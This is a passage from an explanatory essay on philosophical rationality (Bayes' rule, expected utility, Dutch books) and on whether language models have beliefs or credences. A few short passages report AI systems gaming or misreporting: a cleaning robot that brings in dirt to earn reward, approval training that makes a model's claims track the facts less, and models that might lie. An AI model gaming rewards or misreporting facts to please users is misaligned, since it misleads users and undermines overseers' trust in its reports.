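# Rationality and reasoning in AI systems and in the people who rely on them

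## What do rationality and reasoning mean in philosophy?

In philosophy, rationality is the standard by which people judge beliefs, choices and trains of thought as good or bad of their kind. Someone who looks at the evidence and still believes that the earth is flat falls short of this standard. So does someone who wants to catch a train, knows it leaves at nine and sets off at ten. Reasoning is moving in steps from some beliefs or intentions to new or revised ones. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have turned parts of the standard into exact rules, which computer scientists have long used to specify what an intelligent machine should do.

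Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the old rules of rationality newly relevant. Those rules govern beliefs and goals, and it is unclear whether a language model has either. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for advice on what to think or do, and the same rules help determine when they are right to take that advice.

### Belief, action and fit

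Theoretical rationality concerns what to believe, and practical rationality concerns what to do. Someone wondering whether it will rain weighs evidence, while someone wondering whether to go for a walk weighs the reasons for and against going. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) also distinguishes the two kinds of reasoning by their results, which are beliefs and intentions. A belief should fit the world, so people should drop a belief when they discover that it is false. With an intention, people act to make the world fit it. Someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that they haven't gone yet has no reason to abandon the plan, and will normally go.

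Either kind of reasoning can go wrong. Wallace and Kiesewetter give a practical example, in which a person reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it is time to get back to a conference paper. This is called akrasia, or weakness of will. Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On a narrow view, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, so an adviser who never acts can still complete it. Others think it extends to the intention, or even to the action itself. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a series of thoughts reasoning. Some require the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw it for that reason (the taking condition).

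Philosophers also distinguish between structural and substantive rationality, in both belief and action. Structural rationality is having attitudes that fit one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. One can see that these beliefs conflict without checking whether any of them is true. Substantive rationality is having attitudes that respond correctly to one's reasons and evidence. A believer in astrology may have consistent opinions that are substantively irrational because the evidence is against them.

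Structural norms are the easier of the two kinds to test from outside, because the critic doesn't need to know what the person knows about their options. To judge whether someone is sensible to aim for medical school, a critic needs to know what that person knows about the costs, the odds of getting through and the working life of a doctor. But if the person intends to go, believes that the entrance exam is compulsory and has no intention of taking it, something has gone wrong whatever the costs and odds are.

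People can also meet the requirements of coherence without having good reasons for their beliefs. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he concludes that he can fly, his beliefs fit together better than if he denied it, but this gives him no good reason for any of them. Because of cases like this, many philosophers separate the demand for coherence from the demand to follow one's reasons. Some, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. Most epistemologists (philosophers of knowledge and belief) use it more broadly and consider ignoring the evidence clearly irrational.

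Coherence seems to be a different demand from having attitudes that are each supported by one's reasons. The two might be the same if incoherence guaranteed that at least one attitude lacked support. That seems true of flatly contradictory beliefs, but not of an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone's evidence permits being either 60% or 61% confident that a claim is true, and so either 40% or 39% confident that it is false. If they are 61% confident that it is true and 40% confident that it is false, the evidence supports each attitude, but the two are incoherent because they total 101%. One could reply that evidence never permits more than one level of confidence, but that is a strong claim. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, conclude that structural rationality, the kind that requires coherence, is not a matter of responding to reasons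 of any kind.

All of this assumes something that can be rational or irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a toaster as an example of something arational, meaning that the norms of rationality do not apply to it and so it cannot break them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply and the person fails to meet them. This difference affects how to interpret bad results. A library can hold two books that contradict each other without being irrational. A machine that contradicts itself might be a poor reasoner or might be more like the library, and the contradiction alone is not enough to tell which.

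### Credences and Bayes' rule

People are surer of some things than of others. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so that someone who is 70% confident of rain has a credence of 0.7 in it. Most philosophers who work with credences hold that they should obey the axioms of probability, a view known as probabilism. In words, the axioms come to this:

- No credence is below 0.
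- A claim that is true as a matter of logic gets a credence of 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

A person's credences in a claim and in its denial must therefore add up to 1. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain must be 30% confident that it won't. Like other structural norms, this one doesn't determine whether 70% is reasonable given how the sky looks.

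Bayes' rule covers what happens when evidence arrives. Write P(H) for the credence in a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), and P(H given E) for the credence in it on the supposition that the evidence E is true. Then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

The rule raises the probability of a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes the evidence more likely than it was overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* gives an example. Suppose 3% of a population uses heroin, and a drug test correctly flags 95% of users and correctly clears 90% of non-users. Joe, picked at random from this population, tests positive. How likely is it that he uses heroin?

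Out of 10,000 people like Joe, 300 are users, and the test flags 285 of them. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,700 non-users, or 970 people. So 285 of the 1,255 positive results belong to users, and the probability that Joe is a user is about 0.227. That is more than seven times what it was before the test, but he is still probably not a user. People often get this wrong by treating a fairly reliable test as conclusive and forgetting how rare users are. If Joe also tested positive on a second such test, with errors independent of the first, 0.227 would serve as the new prior and the probability would rise to about 0.74.

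So far this is undisputed arithmetic. Philosophers add a norm called conditionalization, which says that a person who learns E and nothing more should set their new credence in H equal to their old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. The person first lowers their credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The credences in any two remaining possibilities keep their old ratio, since the evidence gave no grounds for favouring either.

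Even a person who follows both norms may end up with odd opinions. Nearly everyone would say that seeing a hundred black ravens, and no ravens of any other color, should make one more confident that the next will be black. The two norms alone do not require this, because confidence goes up with some coherent priors and down with others. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians add further rules, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to, and those rules have long been controversial.

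### Expected utility

The standard rule for choice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the chooser prefers an outcome. These preferences need not be selfish, since a person can prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the chooser performs the act.

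The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (utility 0) and walking dry and free if it does not (utility 10). Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

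Now suppose that the walker minds the rain less, so that the utilities are 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free. The order of preference is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. A ranking of the outcomes is therefore not enough to apply the theory, which also depends on how strongly the chooser prefers one outcome to another.

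Expected utility theory is the leading account of instrumental rationality, which means choosing what serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of the theory's rivals, lists well-known difficulties with infinite values, goods that can't readily be compared, probabilities too vague for a single number, and people who dislike risk for its own sake. The theory also provides no grounds for criticising the goals themselves, so someone who efficiently pursues a dreadful goal still counts as rational.

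### Dutch books and money pumps

Why should credences obey the probability axioms, or preferences line up neatly? The most famous answers involve losing money.

Suppose two teams are playing a final that one of them must win. A fan has a credence of 0.6 that the Reds will win and 0.5 that the Blues will. These sum to 1.1, which violates the probability axioms. Assume the fan values a ticket that pays $1 if a team wins at $1 times their credence that it will win. The fan will then pay 60 cents for a ticket on the Reds and 50 cents for a ticket on the Blues. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the fan will spend $1.10 to get back $1, whichever team wins.

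| | Reds win | Blues win |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the Reds, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on the Blues, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Each bet looks fair to the fan, but together they lose the fan ten cents whoever wins. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. If the fan's credences summed to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them. The fan would accept 90 cents for the pair and then owe a dollar.

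Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti put forward the argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A theorem generalises the example by showing that any betting prices that violate the axioms leave the person who holds them open to a Dutch book. The converse matters just as much, as Hájek illustrates in *Dutch Book Arguments*. People who violate a given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to follow the rule, because people who follow it will die too. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the axioms are safe from any Dutch book. Together the two theorems are meant to show that incoherent credences have a defect that coherent ones lack, and that a person could find this defect by thought alone, without learning anything about the match.

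A money pump is the same kind of argument, applied to preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story set in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000, and prefers it to B, an associate professorship at $5,500, because A carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the recruit prefers B to C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. But C pays a lot more than A, so the recruit prefers C to A. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each time in return for a $20 bribe. The recruit gladly accepts each swap and ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then start again.

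The simple version of the argument fails against a recruit with foresight. Knowing that the last swap leads back to A at a cost, the recruit will take C and stop there. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different sequence of offers, all of which the recruit knows in advance. The recruit can first pay a small fee to keep A for good. If the recruit declines, the next offer is to swap A for B, and if the recruit declines that too, the last offer is to swap A for C. A recruit who refuses all three offers keeps A for free.

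The recruit reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between B now and C later, and the recruit would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus a fee and B, and if the fee is small enough, the recruit still prefers A. So foresight leads the recruit to pay for something that was free. The book uses arguments of this kind to defend most of the assumptions about preference from which expected utility theory follows.

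### Is being exploitable a mistake?

Many of the objections to these arguments concern the kind of fault they expose. The fan with the two tickets may never meet a bookmaker, may hate gambling or may simply decline the bets. Incoherent credences can even make money, since someone who took the opposite side of each bet in the table would gain ten cents for sure. If exploitation were a real danger, it would give the fan a practical reason to change, as a threat does. Hájek reports a comparison by the philosopher David Christensen: if Bayesian "Thought Police" tortured everyone whose credences broke the axioms, breaking them would be unwise, but the torture would not show that those credences were faulty as beliefs.

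One response, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the bets only dramatize the fan's real trouble, which is putting two values on one thing. The two tickets together guarantee a dollar, but the fan values them at $1.10 when they are priced separately. That is inconsistent whether or not anybody profits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* accepts part of this, but notes that it assumes two bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. A person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to risk $4 on both. Some breaches of the axioms also involve no double valuation. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof might be only fairly confident that it is true. This breaches the axioms because the theorem is a necessary truth and they require certainty in it, but the person hasn't put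 two values on anything.

Another response appeals to accuracy instead of betting. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score for a set of credences is the sum of their squared distances from those values, so lower is better. With credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the fan scores 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if the Reds win and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if the Blues do. Lowering the credences to 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, changes the scores to 0.405 and 0.605, so the coherent pair is more accurate whoever wins. James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, argued in 1998 that for any incoherent credences there are others that are certain to be more accurate. The argument needs some agreement on how to measure accuracy, but the fault it identifies is in the beliefs themselves, so it applies even to someone who never bets.

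*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects both Dutch book and money pump arguments, holding that attitudes should not be judged by the choices they lead to. This objection seems stronger against Dutch book arguments, which concern beliefs, than against money pump arguments, which concern preferences. Preferences are there to guide choice, so the bad choices they lead to are at least relevant to whether they are rational.

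### The textbook agent and the language model

Artificial intelligence adopted the practical half of this tradition and left out much of the rest. In the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) tie rationality to expected success given what the agent has perceived. In their example, a pedestrian crosses an apparently safe road and is hit by a door that falls off an aeroplane. Crossing was rational because it would usually have succeeded and nobody could have foreseen the door. The study notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* reproduce a fuller definition, in which a rational agent picks the action that it can expect to do best on its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in. The designer chooses the measure and can choose badly. Russell and Norvig warn that a clever cleaning robot rewarded for the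 amount of dirt it picks up will carry dirt in each morning to clean it up again.

That definition does not mention beliefs. A chess program that plays endgames by looking up each move in a stored table of perfect play is, by the textbook standard, as rational as an endgame player can be. But its success does not come from representing the position, wanting to win and choosing accordingly, which is what a philosopher would look for. Hofweber and colleagues call the textbook notion "deflationary" and the philosopher's notion "representational", since the latter is a standard for the inner states that produce behaviour. They think the difference has practical consequences. People predict one another's behaviour from their beliefs and desires, and that method may fail with a machine whose success has some other source.

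*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) goes further and denies that maximising utility is rationality at all. It argues, among other things, that if the two were the same, nobody could act rationally but unethically. This argument is unconvincing, because utility in decision theory usually measures what the agent prefers, and an agent with unethical preferences can still maximise it. The article's better objection is that people ordinarily connect rationality with having and giving reasons, which a score on a performance measure leaves out. Computer scientists have also refined the definition, for instance to allow for limited computing power, a case of what philosophers and psychologists call bounded rationality. The question remains open, and in 2025 the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling and the philosopher Brian Hedden built a joint course around it, as MIT's *The philosophical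 puzzle of rational artificial intelligence* reports.

Language models are a harder case than the chess table because of how they work. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, software repeatedly picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights until the model's probabilities match how text continues in an enormous collection of writing. Later training shifts those probabilities. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns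 to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to score well. This can favour answers that are helpful, brief or true over those that are merely likely as text. A reasoning model has been trained further, typically in large part on problems whose answers a computer can check, to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, so working through a problem at length can change the answer, much as working on paper does for a person. At every stage the probabilities are for pieces of text, so a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next word does not thereby have a credence of 0.9 that Paris is the capital of France.

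## Do the norms of rationality apply to AI systems at all?

A language model can be irrational only if it has the kinds of state that the norms of rationality govern, such as beliefs and goals. If it has none, it is arational, like a toaster. So anyone who calls a model irrational for contradicting itself, or for pursuing a goal badly, needs some reason to think that it has beliefs and goals. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, partly because they disagree about how these systems work, but more because they disagree about what it takes for anything to have a belief.

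### What beliefs are supposed to do

Hofweber and colleagues think that a simple argument for language models having beliefs is too quick. The argument is that ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something also believes it, so ChatGPT has at least one belief. They respond that something can carry information without knowing it. People can learn the capital of France from a dictionary, or learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

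Some philosophers doubt that anything inside a language model represents the world at all. Hofweber and colleagues grant that something does, and argue that there is still a problem:

1. Different mental states have different standards of correctness. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake merely because it is false. Someone who believes it has, even if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen.
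2. Truth is the standard for belief. If a state isn't defective when it is false, it isn't a belief.
3. In a model that has had only pre-training, internal states do their job when they help to predict text, whether or not they are true.
4. So the internal states of a model with only this training are not beliefs.

The argument still applies to a model that builds a detailed picture of the world in order to predict text. A true picture will usually predict text better than a false one, but not always. If the training text consisted entirely of horoscopes, a picture in which the planets govern people's moods would predict it better than astronomy would.

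Later training can change the standard of correctness for a model's internal states, because human raters can reward truthful answers. The states then also have the function of helping to produce true answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can make them beliefs. They allow that this could also happen if a camera made the states responsive to what is in front of it, or if developers pre-trained the model on text they had selected for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for.

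If truth is the standard, the norms of coherence follow, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Joyce's accuracy argument for obeying the probability axioms applies to a model that aims at truth as it does to a person. This reasoning doesn't extend to a pure text predictor, because text on the internet contains contradictions and a faithful copy will reproduce them. Real chatbots have been trained both to predict text and to be truthful, so when one contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed at truthfulness or succeeded at reproducing inconsistent text.

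The third step may prove too much, because the same reasoning would make reproductive success the standard for human beliefs. Natural selection favored true beliefs only so far as they helped our ancestors leave offspring. Most philosophers would rather say that tracking the truth became a function in its own right because it aided reproduction, as pumping blood became the function of the heart. But then a text predictor's representation of the world could acquire the same function by helping it predict text, and some models might have beliefs before any rater has seen their answers.

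### Does a rater's approval make truth the standard?

Raters can only reward what they think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out. This makes no difference when the raters are right. But if most of them believe the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model that repeats it earns a reward and one that corrects it does not. The false answer is then the good one by the standard that the training enforces. Truth is still only a means, though now to the raters' approval rather than to predicting text, as in the original argument.

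One reply is that no standard of correctness comes from a perfect teacher. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same difficulty in a frog. A state in the frog's brain fires when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the state stood for whatever sets it off, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore say that it stands for what it has the function of detecting, and that a history of selection fixes this function. Mollo and Millière similarly argue that training on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factual accuracy. The reply is convincing where raters check answers against good sources, since an answer's truth then helps explain why they approved it, but much less convincing where they go by what sounds right.

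*Machine Bullshit* (2025) shows that training a model to win human approval can make its claims depend less on the facts. In one experiment, the researchers compared the information available to a model, which was positive, negative or missing, with what the model then claimed. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association was 0.575 before a round of training on human feedback and 0.269 after it. The researchers found no comparable loss when they estimated the model's beliefs from multiple-choice questions, so the training had mainly weakened the model's tendency to report the facts rather than its grasp of them.

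That training rewarded immediate user satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that feedback from careful fact-checkers would have the same effect. It does show that human feedback alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. It also casts some doubt on the idea that feedback is what turns internal states into beliefs, because whatever tracked the facts in this model survived despite the feedback.

Reasoning models avoid part of the problem, because a computer can check many of the answers they train on without relying on a rater's opinion. If Hofweber and colleagues are right about what makes a state a belief, there is a stronger case that such a model has beliefs about arithmetic than about history or medicine, where the reward still depends largely on someone's opinion.

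### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Coherence norms for credences are also difficult to apply to a model because it assigns probabilities to tokens, not claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which links the two through the probabilities that a model gives to agreeing and disagreeing when asked whether a claim is true.

Suppose someone asks a model "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and reads off the probabilities of its possible replies. The numbers in this example are invented.

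| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Other ways of assenting ("Sure", "Indeed") | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.18 |
| Other ways of dissenting ("Never", "Not at all") | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.12 |

Taking the probability of "yes" as the credence would give 0.60. That is too low, because the model can also agree in other words. Adding those in gives 0.66, which is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies such as a refusal to discuss the matter, and these reveal nothing about whether the model believes the claim. The definition therefore leaves them out. Write as(p) for the total probability of the replies that assent to a claim p, and ds(p) for the total probability of those that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

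cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here that is 0.66 ÷ 0.88 = 0.75. For practical purposes, Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.60 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.77. They leave out replies like "I am quite sure that it is" because counting them would partly prejudge a separate question, whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credences.

The definition allows a model's credences to be incoherent. If the same model gave 0.28 to assenting and 0.52 to dissenting when asked whether Canberra is *not* the capital, its credence in that claim would be 0.35. The two credences would sum to 1.10, like those of the football fan who overpaid for two tickets. A usable measure has to allow incoherence, because otherwise no model could break the norm.

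The measure's inventors acknowledge that it captures only revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, so it fails for any model that can lie. Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, raise the more basic objection that there is no reliable way to convert the probability of a string of tokens into a credence in what the string means.

A person who is 75% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has to answer yes or no, will probably say yes every time because it is the likelier answer. Saying yes only three times out of four would be odd. In a text predictor, a probability of 0.75 might mean only that three quarters of writers would agree. The formula gives a definite number for almost any claim, but treating that number as a degree of belief requires separate evidence that it behaves like one, for instance by guiding what the model later advises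 or does.

### Representations and dispositions to act

Other philosophers look for belief in how a system's internal states and behaviour fit together. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Sceptics deny that language models represent the world. Bender and Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It has never seen a tree or a coconut, and they argue that when one islander writes about a newly invented catapult, the octopus has no idea what the words refer to. A model trained only on text would, they argue, be in the same position. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough reader of text can form hypotheses about what produced it, as scientists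 do about particles they can't see. They add that the objection doesn't apply to the many models that now take in images as well.

Their best evidence comes from a network called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal activity, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity to change the state of a square. The network's next moves changed to match the edited board.

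Later work complicates this, because it suggests that the network relies on many local rules rather than one consistent method. Still, it is hard to describe what happens when researchers edit a square without saying that something in the network stands for that square. It is much harder to show that a network has beliefs about the real world. Millière and Buckner report work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth.

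A model could represent a board without wanting to win. On most accounts, beliefs and desires are understood in terms of each other, and to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file is broken and wants to fix it, though the user supplies the goal, the agent often starts each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in the wording of a request can change what it does.

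The complaint that an AI system's goals are borrowed seems the least serious of these complaints, because employees also pursue goals that others give them. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. If a disposition disappears when the request is rephrased, the behaviour may serve no goal, in which case instrumental rationality would not apply to it.

The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests another test for belief, one that concerns rationality directly. Helton argues that believers are obliged to give up a belief when strong evidence turns up against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. If she is right, a state that a system can't revise in response to evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot can change its mind within a conversation by adapting to what appears there, even though its weights stay fixed while people use it.

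If that is right, it also challenges Hofweber and colleagues, who hold that norms for revising beliefs do not yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. They accept that people get evidence from what others tell them. It is hard to see why a web page that a chatbot finds and uses to correct its answer should not count as evidence in the same way.

### Making sense of strange behaviour

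Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett think that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. On this view, a system's internal workings are largely irrelevant. Suppose an observer sees a woman fill a glass at the tap and drink it. She may be thirsty and believe that the tap gives water, or she may want to be ill and believe that it gives poison. Both explanations fit her behavior, but the observer prefers the first because it makes her out to be more sensible and more often right.

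Davidson called this preference the principle of charity. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), which applies the principle to the analysis of arguments, explains that Davidson took it to be a necessary condition of interpreting anyone. Without it, almost any behaviour would fit almost any set of beliefs.

This changes the question of whether the norms apply. For Hofweber and colleagues, a system can be subject to the norms and still do badly by them, and experiments have to determine how badly. For an interpretationist, a system has to follow the norms fairly well before it counts as having beliefs. A model with mild inconsistencies is then an imperfect reasoner, as people are, but a model whose answers fit no sensible set of beliefs is arational rather than a terrible reasoner. If next-word predictors turned out to be incoherent by design, an interpretationist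 would have to ask how incoherent a system can be and still have beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply the interpretationist's idea in an experiment. They infer a single hidden number from some of a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. The number is a useful predictor for highly capable models, and its predictions generally improve as models become more capable. The Minimal Assent Connection requires this kind of evidence, since a number that predicts answers to quite different questions plays part of the role of a belief. The evidence won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a belief must also have truth as its standard.

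Capable models still do baffling things, and people can be too charitable when interpreting them. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this puzzle with one that social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures. In the 1930s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa believed that witchcraft passes from father to son, and that an examination after death can prove that a man was a witch. These beliefs seem to imply that if one man is proven a witch, all the men in his clan are witches, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. An outsider can call this irrational, look for a point to the practice that he or she has missed, or explain it by something other than reasons.

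Browning and Theunissen argue that the pragmatic, pluralist methods social scientists developed for such cases also suit language models. They say these methods help an observer judge when behaviour really is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. The verdict can differ from one of a system's behaviours to another.

A model's mistake on an old riddle might have a non-rational explanation. Suppose someone asks a model whether two kilograms of feathers or one kilogram of steel is heavier, and it replies that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to the usual riddle, which compares a kilogram of each and appears widely online. If the model answers correctly when feathers and steel are replaced with rice and sand, the familiar wording explains the mistake better than a strange belief about feathers does. Millière and Buckner report failures on variants of this riddle by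 models that could solve advanced mathematics problems. If a model defended its answer across many wordings and drew further conclusions from it, an explanation in terms of belief would become more plausible.

### From answering questions to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that philosophers have made the question harder than it is. They start from something any user can observe, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whoever knows things believes them. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

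They claim only that each of these links is a reasonable inference, like inferring an intention from someone's actions, rather than true by definition. They also don't think anyone has to inspect the network first, since people recognise one another's minds without examining neurons.

Much of Cappelen and Dever's case is a reply to bad objections. Critics often say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* linen and cotton. They also give little weight to lists of blunders, because young children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single blunder as decisive, but an interpretationist will still want to know whether the rest of the behaviour makes enough sense.

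The argument depends mainly on its opening observation. A pocket calculator reliably answers many kinds of arithmetic questions, yet few people would credit it with knowledge. So either the calculator answers questions only in a thin sense, or the step from answers to knowledge fails. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT also understands what people ask it, and that the range of its abilities makes this obvious. But the sceptic disputes that it understands, and getting correct information from something, as people do from a dictionary, doesn't settle whether it understands.

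Sceptics can use the same links to argue in the opposite direction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, that it can't plausibly have them, and that its words are therefore meaningless. They agree with Cappelen and Dever that meaningful speech and intention go together, but they are more certain that chatbots intend nothing, while Cappelen and Dever are more certain that chatbots tell people things. Fictionalists take a halfway position, on which talk of a chatbot's beliefs is a useful pretence. They can still predict a chatbot's answers from its "beliefs", but have no grounds for calling it irrational.

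### The model, the conversation or the character

People who say that ChatGPT believes something may mean the model, a network with fixed weights that serves many conversations at once. They may also mean whatever they are talking to in one conversation, or the character the model is playing, such as the helpful assistant or a pirate that a user has asked for.

Whether an AI system violates norms of coherence depends on what we count as the believer. A chatbot might tell one user that free will is an illusion and another that it is real. If the model is the believer, it seems to have contradictory beliefs. If each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagree, which violates no norm of coherence. If the chatbot was voicing two characters in a play, perhaps nobody believed either claim. Similarly, a Dutch book or money pump assembled from a hundred separate conversations reveals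 incoherence only if a single believer accepted every bet or trade.

Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the worry about unstable behaviour by suggesting that different conversations might involve different agents. A chatbot that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday might be two agents, and the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poems. Alternatively, they suggest that there is one agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. This would preserve the steady goal, but the Minimal Assent Connection doesn't work for an agent that lies.

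If every contradiction in an AI system's answers were a sign of two believers, no believer would ever contradict itself, so the boundary between believers needs independent support. Some comes from the fact that everything already said in a conversation feeds into the next answer, while separate conversations share only the weights. A sensible division might attribute to the model the facts its weights store, such as the capital of France, and to the conversation what arises there, such as the aim of winning a particular game of chess. On that division, contradictory answers about the capital of France count against the model, even when it gives them to two different people.

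It is harder to say whether the characters a model plays have beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, a proposal that models learn to infer which persona suits the context and to write as that persona, because pre-training rewards them for continuing text as its writer would. The paper also draws on David Chalmers for a distinction between merely playing a role and realising it. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't believe that his own father was murdered, but he plays the part only for an evening, whereas developers train the model to play the helpful assistant almost all the time. If that role governs what the model concludes and does in nearly every conversation, it is hard to say what more the assistant's beliefs would need to be real.

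Researchers may be able to find part of the answer inside the network. Marks and Tegmark found a roughly consistent direction in models' internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. If a model asserts something in character while its internal activity matches the pattern for false statements, that looks like acting. If the internal activity changes along with the character, that looks more like a change of belief, though caution is needed because probes have had trouble with negated sentences. The choice of believer also affects how credences are measured. The Minimal Assent Connection uses the probability that the model answers "yes" to a bare question. If the text before the question tells the model to speak as a flat-earther, that probability will change. Whether the new number is the model's credence or only the character's depends on whose belief it was supposed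 to measure.

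## Are a language model's degrees of belief coherent, and do they follow Bayes' rule?

If a language model has degrees of belief, or something close enough to test, researchers can check whether these obey the probability axioms at any one time and whether they change as Bayes' rule requires when evidence arrives. Researchers have run many such tests since 2024, and the results depend heavily on how they ask their questions. According to one philosophical argument, though, part of the answer can be settled without testing.

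### An argument that text predictors must be incoherent

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that language models are bound to make incoherent forecasts, however capable they become, because of how software picks each next word from the model's probabilities.

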